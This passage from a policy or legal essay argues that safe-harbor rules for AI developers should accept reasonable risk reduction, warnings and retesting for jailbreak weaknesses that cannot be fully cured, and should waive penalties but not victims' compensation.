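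A cure requirement is hard to apply to AI because developers can't completely cure some weaknesses. If the law requires a full cure, a developer gains no protection by looking for jailbreaks that it can only make harder to carry out. For these weaknesses, a legislature could ask the developer to reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can, warn the people affected and test again to show that the change worked. Requiring someone outside the company to choose some of the tests would also help, because the developer couldn't then earn protection with easy ones.

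A safe harbor that blocks claims for compensation as well as punishment makes injured people pay for the developer's incentive to test. It would be better to follow the EPA and forgive only the punishment, so that the developer still has to compensate anyone its product hurt. That would remove the extra cost of knowing about a flaw, which made testing a losing choice in the earlier worked example, without making it cheaper to cause harm.
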